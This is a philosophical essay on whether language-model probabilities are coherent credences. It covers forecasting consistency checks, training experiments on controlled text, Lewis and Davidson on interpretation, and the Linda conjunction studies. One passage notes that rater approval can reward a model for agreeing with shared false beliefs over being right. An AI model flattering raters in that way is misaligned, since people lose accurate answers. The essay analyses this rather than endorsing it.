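For the bridge numbers, the gain is about 0.095. Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed when the gain is at least 0.01, roughly the gain from forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 also have a sum that differs from 1 by 0.1, so the possible improvement in Brier score is the same. But under the logarithmic rule, their gain is nearly six times that from 0.5 and 0.6, because the rule heavily penalises mistakes close to 0 and 1.

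The ten checks included the complement rule, rewordings and several rules for "and" and "or". The *conditional check* tests whether c(P) × c(Q | P) = c(P and Q), the usual formula for conditional credence. The forecasters were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o1-mini, o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three sizes of Llama 3.1, some with more than one style of prompt. The questions came from two forecasting websites and from news articles, and concerned events after the models' training data ended. Each question went to the model separately.

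Even o1-mini, which OpenAI had trained to reason before answering, failed the complement check on 58 per cent of the website questions and 52 per cent of the news questions. Forecasters that did worse on the conditional check were also less accurate. The correlation between their violations of it and their Brier scores was 0.92 on the website questions and 0.71 on the news questions. Complement violations were a poorer guide to accuracy, with correlations of 0.60 and −0.36. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that better models are likely to be both more coherent and more accurate, and that they tested few forecasters. But error rates on a standard test of general knowledge had correlations of only 0.55 and 0.38 with the Brier scores, so general ability may not fully explain the link between coherence and accuracy.

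Researchers also tried to improve GPT-4o-mini's forecasts. A program asked the model about a related claim, such as the negation, found the trader's best prices, and returned the new price for the original question. This made the forecasts more coherent on the checks the program used, but did not reliably help on other checks or make the forecasts more accurate.

A repair can make an individual answer less accurate without contradicting the theorem, which guarantees only a better total for all the claims together. Suppose the bridge claim is true and a repair lowers its probability from 0.7 to 0.55 and that of its negation from 0.6 to 0.45. The squared error on the negation falls from 0.36 to about 0.20, but the error on the claim itself rises from 0.09 to about 0.20, so anyone who asked only about the claim gets a worse answer. Repairing pairs of answers also doesn't guarantee coherence.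 If a model gives 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 to three successive rewordings of a question, averaging each answer with the next turns the first two into 0.55 and 0.65, which still disagree.

Later studies support the link between coherence and accuracy. Andrews and Sarkar found it when comparing different models. Potash also found it when comparing questions within each model, where it can't be due to some models being better than others.

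### Whether a model's numbers are supposed to be accurate

Anyone can calculate a Brier score for any list of numbers, even rescaled telephone numbers, but inaccuracy is a fault only in numbers that are supposed to be close to the truth. Hofweber and colleagues therefore apply probabilism only to models whose training aims at truth.

Accuracy arguments depend on truth being the standard of correctness, which it is for beliefs but not for imaginings. If you imagine that you are the head chef at a French restaurant, it doesn't matter that you aren't, but if you believe it, your belief is defective, however much it improves your confidence in the kitchen. A model that has only learned to predict text might contain a representation of the world that helps it predict. But the model's standard is fit to the text, so a simpler, false representation would be better by that standard if it predicted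 the text better. Accuracy arguments therefore have no force for a purely pre-trained model.

Accuracy about the world can conflict with fit to the training text. Suppose that in the training text, 70 per cent of answers to the question about the bridge are "yes", and so are 60 per cent of answers to the question about its negation. Pre-training scores the model's next-token predictions with the logarithmic rule, so the best probabilities are 0.7 and 0.6, with average penalties of 0.611 and 0.673. The coherent replacements, 0.55 and 0.45, have higher penalties of 0.658 and 0.718 because they describe what people write less accurately, but together they are closer to the truth about the bridge, whichever answer is correct.

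Hofweber and colleagues attribute this conflict to incoherent training text, but disagreement between writers isn't enough to produce it. If 70 per cent of writers think the bridge opened before 1900, the rest think it didn't, and all answer both questions, the frequencies of "yes" are 0.7 and 0.3. Each consistent writer is at the corner (1, 0) or (0, 1) of the square, and any average of those two corners is coherent. Frequencies of 0.7 and 0.6 require either that some writers contradict themselves or that different people answer the two questions. The second seems likely enough, since someone who asks whether the bridge did *not* open before 1900 probably has a reason to doubt that it did.

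Hofweber and colleagues' main example of training for truth is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers adjust the model to earn higher ratings. If raters reward truthful answers, training selects internal states for their contribution to truthfulness, and those states can become beliefs. Connecting a model to a camera or training it on text chosen for being true could have the same effect. Text that just happened to be true would not be enough, because whether the states are beliefs depends on their function.

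A model with both kinds of training would be subject to two standards. If it then gives 0.7 and 0.6, it may have failed to be coherent, or it may have matched its training text correctly. Hofweber and colleagues suggest separating these explanations by training models on text whose consistency researchers control.

### Models trained on controlled text

Betz and Richardson had already reported one such experiment in 2023, in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*. They trained small models on an artificial language with 200 names and two relations, "ranks below" and "ranks above". Its sentences have simple logical connections. For example, if a ranks below b and b ranks below c, then a ranks below c. The training texts were consistent, but the credences elicited from the models were not coherent.

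One suggested reason for a model's incoherence is a voting paradox. Suppose that one text ranks three things in the order a, b, c, another b, c, a, and a third c, a, b. Each ranking is consistent, but two of the three put a before b, two put b before c, and two put c before a, so a model that adopts the majority view on each pair ends up with a circular ranking. The frequencies, two-thirds for each of the three claims, are coherent, so the paradox explains contradictory verdicts better than it explains incoherent credences.

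In a second phase, the models generated texts that expressed their provisional credences, trained on those texts, and gradually became more coherent. When Betz and Richardson introduced new evidence, models that continued this self-training also adjusted their related credences in roughly the right way. Self-training supplies no new facts, so a model can apparently become more coherent without any reward for truth. If so, a model's coherence is not a sign that its states have truth as their standard.

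Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, used a richer language that included "and", "or", "not", "is true" and "is false". They generated a corpus of 204 million tokens from 100,000 facts, such as where a person studied, taken from the public database Wikidata. They added noise by letting up to four of the ten sentences about each fact name a wrong object. A model with 83 million parameters, trained from scratch on this corpus, learned more than 90 per cent of the facts.

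The model's probabilities were still far from coherent. Its probabilities for a sentence and its negation should have summed to 1, but the sum was off by 0.22 on average. Hase and colleagues also report errors of 0.34 for "and" and 0.21 for "or", but they calculated these by multiplying the probabilities of the two parts. That method is valid only for independent claims, so these figures don't measure incoherence alone. The researchers conclude that the model memorised sentences containing the logical words without learning what the words mean.

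The negation error may also come from the training text. The sentences that called a fact true or false were as noisy as the facts, but the labels on negated sentences were always correct. A fact might be labelled "true" in seven sentences out of ten while its negation was never labelled true. A model that matched this text perfectly would give the fact and its negation probabilities of 0.7 and 0, which sum to 0.7 instead of 1. So the experiment does not fully distinguish a model that fails to be coherent from one that has learned the text well. Hofweber and colleagues view the experiment more favourably, because they think the model's probabilities tracked the incoherence in the data and that this largely supports the effectiveness of rational norms. By their own account, though, a model that wasn't trained for truth isn't subject to those norms, so its errors are not irrational.

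The same study tested the effect of changing a fact in a trained model. The researchers trained the model to say that a person had studied somewhere else, in cases where this should also have changed its answer about the person's occupation. The model learned the new fact every time but gave the right new occupation in only 1 per cent of cases, because the training method changed the first answer without adjusting the connected one.

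### Approval, and scoring one answer at a time

Ordinary further training may not aim at truth as clearly as Hofweber and colleagues' main argument suggests. Raters reward what they believe to be true, a point Hofweber and colleagues raise themselves and compare to the old problem of whether our senses connect us to the world or only to how it appears. Raters also like answers to be helpful, concise and elegant. The comparison with the senses is limited because a person misled by their eyes can often find out by touching the object, whereas a model whose raters share a false belief is rewarded more for agreeing with them than for being right. Approval is therefore a reasonable stand-in for truth on questions that raters can look up, such as when a bridge opened, but a poor one on questions they can't. Rewarding forecasts according to the actual outcome avoids this problem.

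Even a reward for true answers may not give a model the kind of aim that the theorem requires. Suppose a developer gives a model one point for each right answer to a yes/no question. If the model says "yes" with probability x, it earns x on average when the claim is true and 1 − x when it is false. The shortfall from a full point is the absolute difference between x and the truth value, which is the improper scoring rule for which the theorem fails. So training for right answers doesn't make incoherent token probabilities a failure by the standard of that training. The accuracy argument is stronger for probabilities that a model states, if developers score them with the Brier score or another strictly proper rule.

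Developers usually score answers separately, but the Brier score still favors probabilities for a claim and its negation that sum to 1. The two penalties add up to the penalty for the pair, so an incoherent pair gets a larger penalty than necessary. A model with the best possible score would give each question the probability that its information supports, and if it used the same information for both, the two answers would sum to 1. But the pressure toward coherence is weak, because incoherence adds only 0.005 to the penalty for a pair that sums to 1.1, while a model that gives both answers a probability near 0.5 gets a penalty of about 0.5 even if the pair is coherent. If the training questions never include negations, the score puts no pressure on the answers to them.

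The limited evidence available suggests that training for accuracy makes models more coherent, but not fully coherent. Jev, which TypeSafe says it trained for calibrated decisions, came closer than Qwen to satisfying the complement rule but still broke it. Chandak and colleagues' forecasting model became more coherent even though its training did not reward coherence. Scoring related answers together, as Andrews proposes, would penalise the remaining violations directly.

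## The case that coherence is part of what a credence is

Dutch book and accuracy arguments are meant to show that incoherent credences are defective, which presupposes that credences can be incoherent. A defender of premise 1 of the disqualification argument has to deny this. The denial makes little sense if a credence is a feeling, a view Schwarz considers in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*. If strength of belief were a special sensation of conviction, it would be hard to see why people ought to have it at full intensity whenever they think of a logical truth, or why it should guide their choices. The claim that coherence is part of what a credence is becomes more plausible if a state counts as a credence because of its function, since a state that violates the probability axioms may be unable to perform that function.

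The claim has three versions, from strongest to weakest. *Full coherence* requires the numbers to match some probability function exactly. *Approximate coherence* requires every number to be close to its value under a single probability function. *Some coherence* requires only that enough of the right relations hold, even if others fail badly.

Two imaginary models show the difference. The *near-miss* model always gives a claim and its negation numbers that sum to 1.02, such as 0.56 and 0.46, so it is approximately but not fully coherent. The *patchy* model gives numbers that sum to exactly 1 on two-thirds of its pairs and numbers like 0.7 and 0.6 on the rest. It has some coherence but isn't even approximately coherent, because making 0.7 and 0.6 coherent would require changing at least one of them by 0.15 or more. Real models can resemble either. GPT-6.1 Sol's average gap in Potash's test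 was 1.5 percentage points, while Qwen3.8-27B's first-token readout gave "no" to both a claim and its negation in 41 per cent of Li and colleagues' pairs.

### Credences as whatever fits an agent's choices

Ramsey, and later the statistician Leonard Savage, derived an agent's probabilities from its preferences. In Savage's theorem, as Keeling and Street summarise it, the preferences are between acts, each of which leads to some outcome in every possible state of the world. If the preferences satisfy certain axioms, exactly one probability function, combined with a scale of utilities, represents the agent as always preferring the act with the higher *expected utility*. An act's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. One of the axioms is transitivity, which says that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

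On the definitional view, an agent's credences are the values of that function. In his 1929 note *Probability and Partial Belief*, Ramsey replaced his earlier psychological reading of probability with one that treats it as a consistency condition on the theory that we maximise expected utility. If that is all a credence is, nobody can have incoherent ones, because an agent whose choices fit no probability function has no credences at all.

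Suppose we let an agent choose between a prize if the bridge opened before 1900 and the same prize if a ball drawn from an urn of 100 is black. The agent prefers the bridge until the urn holds 55 black balls, then switches to the urn. When the first prize depends instead on the bridge *not* having opened before 1900, it switches at 45. Its credences are 0.55 and 0.45, even if it states 70 and 60 per cent. But if it switches at 70 and 60, or even at 56 and 46, no probability function fits its choices. The definition therefore requires full coherence, and it disqualifies both the near-miss model and the patchy one, provided that their choices follow the same pattern as their stated numbers.

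Not every behavioural definition of credence has this result. De Finetti used the price at which a person would buy or sell a ticket on a claim, and people can name prices of 0.70 and 0.60. Under his definition both numbers are credences, and we need the Dutch book argument to show what is wrong with the pair. Premise 1 follows only if the definition also requires a single probability function to fit all of the agent's choices. Someone who doubts premise 1 needs a reason to accept that definition instead of de Finetti's, and Savage's theorem doesn't provide one. It shows that orderly preferences have a probabilistic representation, but agents with disorderly preferences could still have credences of some other kind.

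A definition could also start from comparisons of confidence instead of choices, an approach that Jason Konek explores using similar theorems. The bridge numbers rank the claim above its negation, and so does any probability function that gives the claim more than 0.5. Their excess of 0.3 shows up only if the agent also compares each claim with something like the urn. Giving 0.6 to "rain and wind" and 0.5 to "rain" is a bigger problem for such a definition, since no probability function ranks "rain and wind" above "rain".

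The choice-based definition is hard to apply to a language model. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that we can offer a person a dollar if P is true or a dollar if Q is true and see which they take, but a model can't receive the dollar and may not care about it. They also thought that models' behaviour was too limited to reconstruct preferences from. This second point is weaker now that developers run models as agents on long tasks, although it is still unclear how far an agent's choices reflect stable preferences of its own. Keeling and Street add that researchers who attribute credences to models don't usually rely on the models' choices, and want the credences to explain what happens inside the model, which a summary of its choices could not do.

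The strict definition based on Savage's theorem also gives implausible results for people. Davidson (2004), in *Problems of Rationality*, imagines someone choosing between a large house for $1,000 a month, a medium one for $800 and a small one for $600. They prefer the large to the medium and the medium to the small, because the rent is only $200 more each time, but they prefer the small to the large because $400 is too big a difference. No combination of probabilities and utilities can represent these circular preferences, so on the strict definition this person has no credences about anything, including tomorrow's weather.

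The best reply is to define an agent's credences as the probabilities that come closest to fitting its choices, and to treat the remaining choices as mistakes. People then have fully coherent credences, even though their behaviour fits them only approximately. This reply saves premise 1, but incoherent outputs then no longer show that a model lacks credences, because a model's behaviour could also fit coherent credences only approximately. The near-miss model would almost certainly qualify, and the patchy model might, if its other choices were orderly enough.

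### Credences as the best interpretation of behaviour

Interpretivism allows for imperfect fit from the start. Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, asks how the physical facts about a person determine what that person believes, desires and means. He imagines someone who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl but nothing yet about his mind, and who must assign him beliefs, desires and meanings that satisfy the common-sense principles connecting these with evidence and behaviour. The *Principle of Charity* requires that Karl believe roughly what we would have believed given his evidence and training. The *Rationalization Principle* requires that his beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does, which Lewis hopes to spell out as doing whatever has the highest expected utility.

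Lewis uses the principles to define what beliefs and desires are, not as a practical method, since nobody has all this information about anyone. A system of states counts as a person's beliefs, desires and meanings if and only if it "more or less" conforms to these principles. If no system did, Karl would have no beliefs. The Rationalization Principle presupposes that Karl's beliefs are "coherent enough to permit the comparison of expected utilities".

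Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.7 that the bridge opened before 1900 and 0.6 that it didn't. The agent can take a sure gain of 5 units of utility, or a gamble that yields 8 if the bridge opened before 1900 and nothing if it didn't. The gamble has an expected utility of 0.7 × 8 = 5.6. The sure gain is worth 5 if we count it as one outcome, but (0.7 × 5) + (0.6 × 5) = 6.5 if we count it as 5 in each of two cases. So whether the gamble is better depends on how we describe the sure gain, and the credences can't explain either choice. The ranking depends on the description for any gamble with a prize between about 7.1 and 9.3. With credences of 0.56 and 0.46, this happens only for prizes between about 8.9 and 9.1.

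Lewis's precondition therefore requires approximate coherence. The near-miss model's numbers leave few comparisons unsettled, so they could well be credences. The patchy model's numbers leave many comparisons unsettled on a third of its questions, which counts against taking those numbers at face value, but an interpreter has other options before concluding that the model is incoherent.

### What an interpreter should do with 0.7 and 0.6

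On the approach Lewis favours, an interpreter gives speech no special authority when assigning beliefs. What Karl says is behaviour to make sense of, along with everything else he does. An interpreter would likewise treat a model's answers of 70 and 60 per cent as evidence about its credences, and look for the assignment that makes the best sense of all its behaviour.

The model may have understood the negative question differently from how it was meant. People sometimes say "yes" to a negative question to confirm the positive claim. If the model did this when asked whether it is true that the bridge did not open before 1900, both numbers concern the same claim, and the interpreter has to explain a difference of 0.1 between them rather than a sum that exceeds 1 by 0.3. The model may also have taken the negative wording as a sign of doubt about the claim, so that the two questions gave it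 different evidence. Its credences in the claim and its negation might then be 0.7 and 0.3 in one session and 0.4 and 0.6 in the other, which is coherent within each session. Davidson similarly treats believing one thing on Monday and its opposite on Tuesday as less puzzling than holding both beliefs at once.

The interpreter can also blame a habit of answering, such as a tendency to say "yes" whatever the question, but that habit should then appear in the model's other answers. Each revision can be tested in this way. If a misread negative is to blame, a clearer question should remove the incoherence, and if the wording acted as evidence, the numbers should agree when both questions come from the same neutral form. If a revision fails its test, the interpreter should give it up. Potash's results already count against a constant bias, because the persistent incoherence he found varied in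 direction.

Without such tests, charity would make incoherence impossible to discover, since an interpreter can always invent another excuse. *Rationality and Charity* (1983) raises this kind of worry against Davidson and others, arguing that psychologists and economists may have good reasons to interpret people as irrational. Lewis can accept this, because his principles only have to hold for the most part, and an interpretation that fits Karl's evidence and training may attribute errors to him. The objection is stronger against anyone who treats coherence as the one principle an interpreter must never give up.

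Sometimes several imperfect interpretations fit equally well. One might assign the bridge claim a credence of 0.55 and treat both answers as errors. Another might assign 0.7 and treat only the answer about the negation as an error, while a third might assign 0.4 and treat only the other answer as one. Lewis calls this the indeterminacy of compromise, and describes two ways to talk about it in his *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983). The cautious way is to attribute only what the best interpretations agree on, which here is a credence somewhere between 0.4 and 0.7. The more daring way is to attribute everything that any of them assigns. On the cautious option, the model has an opinion about the bridge, but nothing in its behaviour or workings fixes that opinion to one decimal place.

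### Deviations against a coherent background

Davidson gives a different reason for thinking that attitudes require coherence. We identify a belief partly by its logical relations to other beliefs. In his example, someone supposedly believes that it is about to rain and that if it rains it pours, but does not believe that it is about to pour. The more such connections are missing, the less reason we have to say that the first belief is about rain. Davidson concludes that someone must be largely rational to have thoughts at all.

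This applies to credences because a credence has to be *in* some proposition. If a model's numbers stay much the same whenever someone inserts "not", the model may not be treating "not" as negation. In that case, the 0.6 isn't a credence in the negation of the bridge claim, though it might be a confused response to the topic of the bridge and its date. The 0.7 might still be a credence in the original claim if the model connected that claim properly with others about the bridge's age, its builders and so on. So Davidson's argument can count against attributing one credence to the model without ruling out others. The review of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains how he extended his theory to degrees of belief, using Richard Jeffrey's method of deriving probabilities from a speaker's preferences about which sentences are true.

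Davidson doesn't require believers to be even approximately coherent everywhere. He says that there is no definite list of basic principles, and that we can make sense of many kinds of deviation if enough rationality surrounds them. Someone can believe both a claim and its negation if they fail to put the two together. But he thinks nobody can believe an obvious contradiction while recognising it as one. By analogy, a believer could make the mistake of giving 0.7 to a claim and 0.6 to its negation in separate answers. If a model appeared to give 0.9 to "the bridge opened before 1900 and did not open before 1900", we would more likely have misunderstood its answer.

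This leads him to answer the objection that people are incoherent too. He describes coming home from work at Princeton, walking into his neighbour's house by mistake and sitting down. When the neighbour's wife offered him a drink, he thought she was being unusually kind in his own house. The furniture was not where he expected it, so he supposed his wife had rearranged it. By his own standards, he should have questioned much sooner whether he was in the right house. But we can describe his mistake only because most of his other beliefs were in order. He knew what a drink was, who the woman was, and that his wife sometimes moved the furniture, and he used these beliefs sensibly to explain what he saw. On this view, human incoherence consists of local failures in a mostly coherent set of beliefs, so it is no evidence that a creature could be incoherent throughout.

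Lewis's postscripts support a similar reply with the example of a mass-produced calculator. A certain physical state of the Texas Instruments 58C counts as having a particular number stored in register 17 because of what that state does in calculators of that type. If a defect stops the state from doing this in one unit, it still counts as having that number stored, because the best interpretation of the whole type assigns that number to it. Lewis thinks a person's state can likewise be a certain belief even if it doesn't play the usual role in that person. But such cases can't be too common, because the interpretation has to fit most members of the kind.

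The calculator comparison fits one bad session better than it fits a whole model. If a model usually gives coherent answers about bridges and once gives 0.7 and 0.6, we can use the interpretation that fits its other sessions to work out what it believes in this one. If every copy of the model gives 0.7 and 0.6 every time, there are no more coherent members of its kind to compare it with, unless we count other models as members. Lewis admits that it may be unclear which kind an individual belongs to, and says that this can make its attitudes indeterminate.

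The near-miss model easily meets Davidson's and Lewis's demands. The patchy model fails too often for its failures to count as rare defects, but two-thirds of its pairs satisfy the complement rule, and that rule is only part of the background that matters. If the model also correctly infers which bridges are older and corrects a date when given new evidence, an interpreter has substantial grounds for treating its numbers as credences. If its other inferences are just as patchy, those grounds are much weaker. Counting violations of the complement rule doesn't settle which is the case.

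Davidson would probably have denied credences to even a perfectly coherent text-only model. According to Marcia Cavell's introduction to his book, he objected to Alan Turing's proposal that a computer thinks if an interrogator can't tell its answers from a person's. Davidson thought that answers alone can't show that a machine means anything, because we also need to observe what in the world causes them. Herrmann and Levinstein also note that models don't share our evolutionary or cultural history, so an interpreter can take less for granted with a model than with another person.

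### Numbers that explain and predict

The explanatory argument does not depend on a general theory of interpretation. According to Keeling and Street, researchers attribute credences to models because they expect credences to play the same causal role in models as in people. In people, for example, credences distinguish two students who choose the same exam answer but differ in how sure they are. A model may follow commands such as "move left" through a text-only environment and then describe its layout correctly. Credences about the layout might explain how it does this. Keeling and Street consider this a possible explanation but not yet the best one, since the model could instead rely on statistical patterns in language.

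A model's numbers can explain its behaviour only if they are coherent. Suppose a model gives 0.8 to rain this afternoon, and we want to predict whether it will advise someone to take an umbrella. The 0.8 supports a prediction only if the model gives a low number to a dry afternoon. If it gives 0.8 to that too, the two numbers support opposite advice equally well. We could then cite one of them as the reason for whatever the model advises, so they don't explain why it gave that advice rather than the opposite.

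Herrmann and Levinstein apply this line of thought to language models. They look for beliefs in a model's internal activations, not in its answers, and propose that a representation counts as belief-like to the extent that it is accurate on questions where the model should know the answer, coherent, similar across subjects, and used to determine the model's output. Coherence, for them, includes giving the same result for sentences with the same meaning. They ask what a model would really believe if it seemed to believe that seven is larger than two but not that two is smaller than or equal to seven. Coherence lets us understand the model as having roughly one view of the world. They compare the role of coherence in their account with its role for Davidson and Lewis.

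In earlier work, Levinstein and Herrmann tested *probes*, small programs that other researchers had trained to tell from a model's activations whether a sentence is true. The probes were more than 80 per cent accurate on a set of common facts. When Levinstein and Herrmann added negated sentences, accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent, even though the probes' training had included some other negated sentences. A probe that treats "Paris is the capital of France" and "Paris is not the capital of France" alike has probably detected something that merely accompanied truth in the original sentences. This incoherence is a good reason not to call what the probe measured a belief, but the model may still represent truth in some other way.

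However, the explanatory argument supports regularity more directly than it supports the probability axioms. A system might always give "A and B" the average of its numbers for A and for B. With 0.5 for rain and 0.8 for wind, it gives 0.65 to both happening, which breaks the conjunction rule. Yet anyone who knows the system's habit can predict its numbers perfectly. A defender can reply that the numbers for rain and wind are credences, and that averaging is a faulty way of combining them. That seems right, but it means that a fault can be regular enough to fit into an explanation without the whole set of numbers being coherent. The argument therefore requires only enough coherence for a number to affect what we should expect the agent to say and do.

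This also answers the charge about people. Their lapses often follow patterns, like the pull towards 0.5 that Zhu and Griffiths describe, and we can still predict what people will do from what they believe. Herrmann and Levinstein say that people are coherent *enough* for theories of belief to be useful. They propose the same standard for models, with belief attributions becoming more useful as coherence increases.

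The near-miss model passes, because an error of two percentage points hardly affects any prediction. Whether the patchy model passes depends on where its failures occur. If they all involve a recognisable kind of question, such as those about unfamiliar bridges, we can attribute no credences to it on that subject and still use its numbers elsewhere. If they have no pattern, then when the model gives a claim 0.7, we can't tell whether it would give the negation 0.3 or 0.6 without asking, and we can predict much less of what it will do from the 0.7 alone.

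## The case that coherence is a standard credences can fail to meet

If a number can help explain what someone does even when the rest of the set is partly incoherent, incoherence looks more like a fault in credences than a sign that there are none. This is the normative claim, that credences ought to be coherent but are still credences when they aren't. The best-known evidence for this claim comes from experiments on people.

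### People who break the conjunction rule

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described an imaginary woman called Linda to 142 students at the University of British Columbia. Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She majored in philosophy, and as a student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They asked the students which was more probable, that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85 per cent of the students chose it.

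Their explanation is that people judge probability by resemblance. Linda seems much more like a feminist than a bank teller, so "feminist bank teller" fits her better than "bank teller" does, even though it can't be more likely to be true. They also tried several other versions of the test and other subjects.

| Task | Respondents | Share breaking the conjunction rule |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the more probable statement about Linda | 142 students | 85% |
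| Rate each statement from 1 to 9 | 119 students | 82% |
| Rate them, with "bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" | 75 students | 57% |
| Choose which statement to bet on for $10 | 60 students | 56% |
| Rate each statement from 1 to 9, after several statistics courses | 64 graduate students | 36% |
| Rank a patient's likely symptoms | 103 physicians | 91% on average |
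| Rank the possible outcomes of a tennis final | 93 people | 72% |

One of the medical problems concerned a woman with a blood clot in her lung. Physicians tended to judge that she was more likely to have both partial paralysis and shortness of breath, a typical symptom, than to have partial paralysis, an atypical one. The tennis question dates from October 1980, after Björn Borg had won his fifth Wimbledon title. Most people thought he was more likely to lose the first set of the next final but win the match than to lose the first set.

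Statistical training helped only when the task made the overlap between the statements easy to see. When the two statements about Linda appeared in a list of eight to rank, 85 per cent of doctoral students in decision science broke the rule, nearly as many as the 89 per cent of students with no training in statistics.

### Did people misread the question?

Someone who takes "Linda is a bank teller" to mean that she is a bank teller and *not* a feminist can rank it lower without breaking any rule. Tversky and Kahneman used the rating scale to test this, because it makes sense to rate two statements separately even if one includes the other. The "whether or not" wording should also have ruled out this misreading, though they concede that some students may have heard it as a hint that Linda is only mildly feminist. The physicians' answers are harder to excuse as a misreading, because 60 of the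 62 who answered a question about it afterwards said they had understood each symptom as one among possibly several.

For the tennis question, another 56 students looked at imaginary match records and marked which outcomes each record fitted. Nearly all of them gave "and" and "lose the first set" their ordinary meanings. This is good evidence that the wording was clear, but these students had not done the ranking.

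Other psychologists attribute the ambiguity to the word "probable", which can mean something like "plausible" in ordinary speech. People make far fewer conjunction errors when a problem asks how many people in a group fit each description. Tversky and Kahneman say this format makes it easier to see that one group contains the other, while their critics say it makes the question less ambiguous.

The betting task is useful because it doesn't mention probability. Someone who wants to win $10 has no reason to choose the more plausible portrait of Linda over the bet that wins in more cases, yet 56 per cent did. Ambiguity could explain some of the drop from 85 per cent, although Tversky and Kahneman suggest that betting makes people think about when each bet pays. Ambiguity doesn't easily explain why 56 per cent still made the error. The bet was imaginary and the group was small, so the exact figure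 matters less than the fact that the error persisted.

### What credences could these people have?

A defender of full coherence could say that a student who bets on the feminist bank teller has coherent credences but misapplied them. It is hard to say, though, which coherent credences those would be. Suppose the student gives the same credence to "bank teller" and "feminist bank teller". The credence in "bank teller" is the sum of the credences in a feminist bank teller and a non-feminist one, so the student must give a credence of 0 to Linda being a bank teller who isn't a feminist, and hardly anybody is that sure. If the student instead gives "bank teller" the higher credence, as most coherent people would, that credence doesn't help explain the bet.

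It seems simpler to say that the student's confidence follows resemblance and is therefore incoherent. This also fits Tversky and Kahneman's finding that 65 per cent of 58 students found an argument from resemblance more convincing than one based on the fact that every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

People's reactions to the error support this description. One student accepted that the conjunction rule was valid and then said, "I thought you only asked for my opinion." When the researchers confronted 24 physicians with their answers, most seemed surprised and dismayed, and none defended their answers. They apparently concluded that they had made an elementary mistake about the patient, not that they had never had an opinion about her.

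None of this counts against the view that credences require only *some* coherence. Davidson's story about walking into the wrong house illustrates how a person can make a local mistake against a background of sensible beliefs. The students who misjudged Linda presumably knew what a bank teller was, and most would have given sensible answers about whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a member of a rock band. The experiments show that people can violate the probability axioms and still have credences, but not that they could do so with any number of violations.

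### Why a norm must be possible to break

If a state had to be coherent to count as a credence, as a figure must have three sides to count as a triangle, then "credences ought to be coherent" would be pointless advice, and Dutch book and accuracy arguments against incoherent credences would apply to no one.

A defender of premise 1 can answer that the criticism applies, for example, to the agent's reports or its dispositions to bet rather than to its credences. Suppose an agent's credences in the bridge claim and its negation are 0.55 and 0.45, but it announces 0.7 and 0.6 and bets accordingly. A bookmaker can still take 0.30 from it. The agent should also expect a worse Brier score than if it had announced its real credences. The expected penalty for each number rises by the square of its distance from the credence, for a total increase of 0.15² + 0.15² = 0.045. We can therefore criticize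 the agent without attributing incoherent credences to it.

This answer, however, changes what the arguments are about. The agent's fault is now a mismatch between its credences and its announcement, which it can fix without changing its mind about the bridge. Coherence has little to do with that kind of fault. An agent with the same credences could announce 0.9 and 0.1, which are coherent, so no Dutch book exists against them and nothing dominates them. But this agent should expect a penalty 0.35² + 0.35² = 0.245 higher than if it announced its actual credences, so by those credences its announcement is worse than 0.7 and 0.6.

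A defender could reply that an incoherent announcement must be a misreport, just as a date of 31 February on a form must be a mistake, whereas an announcement of 0.9 and 0.1 might be sincere. This reply is consistent, but it assumes that credences are always coherent, so it can't be used to support that assumption.

Appealing to dispositions to bet doesn't help either. If these dispositions are credences, as de Finetti's definition implies, then an agent willing to pay 0.70 and 0.60 has incoherent credences. If they are separate from credences, the agent has only failed to bet in line with its credences, which is the same kind of mismatch as a misreport. Christensen's version of the Dutch book argument is also hard to reinterpret this way, because it concerns the credences that sanction the bets.

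So anyone who uses these arguments to defend probabilism should reject the full-coherence version of premise 1. They can accept the weaker versions, which allow credences to be somewhat incoherent, and treat the two arguments as criticisms of whatever incoherence remains. One could consistently keep full coherence by giving up both arguments and treating the probability axioms only as part of a description of what credences are, but probabilism would then no longer be a thesis about how anyone ought to think.

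### Credence as a primitive concept

In *What Are Degrees of Belief?* (2007), Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek attack the definitions usually used to support premise 1. An argument for probabilism has to define degrees of belief and then show that, so defined, they should obey the probability axioms. They think most of the effort has gone into the second step, and that a mistake in the first makes it irrelevant. If degrees of belief are not betting prices, a proof that betting prices should be coherent gives no reason to think degrees of belief should be.

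They argue that several accounts of degrees of belief all fail. De Finetti reduces degrees of belief to betting behaviour, Richard Jeffrey uses betting behaviour only to measure them, and Ramsey, Lewis and Patrick Maher analyse them through preferences and their wider role in decisions. One problem is that people seem able to have degrees of confidence without having preferences. Someone too ill to care about anything could still be more confident that it is daytime than that it will rain tomorrow.

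Eriksson and Hájek conclude that we should treat "degree of belief" as a *primitive* concept, one we don't define in other terms, much as geometers treat "point". We should then build our best theory of rational belief and decision on it. If Eriksson and Hájek are right, credence has no definition from which anyone could derive that credences are coherent.

A defender of premise 1 might reply that a primitive concept gets its meaning from the theory it belongs to, and that the probability axioms are central to the theory of credence. But that theory is about *rational* belief. It implies that a rational agent's credences are coherent, while an irrational agent could still have incoherent ones.

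The proposal also creates a problem for the normative claim. If the usual accounts of credence fail, the arguments for probabilism that depend on them fail too, and we need some other reason to think that credences ought to be coherent. A primitive concept is also hard to apply to an unfamiliar case. With people, we can start from our own experience of being more or less sure and from a lifetime of dealing with others. We have neither with a language model, and without a definition of credence we don't know what to look for.

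### Incoherence as inconsistent belief

Buchanan and Dogramaci explain why credences ought to be coherent without appealing to bets or scoring rules. They find it suspicious that philosophers have to use decision theory to explain what is wrong with a set of beliefs. On their view a credence is a belief about evidential probability, so they can explain incoherence the way we explain ordinary contradictions. If you believe that it will rain or snow, that it won't rain and that it won't snow, your beliefs can't all be true. If you are more confident of rain than of "rain or snow", you believe that rain is more probable than "rain or snow", which can't be true either.

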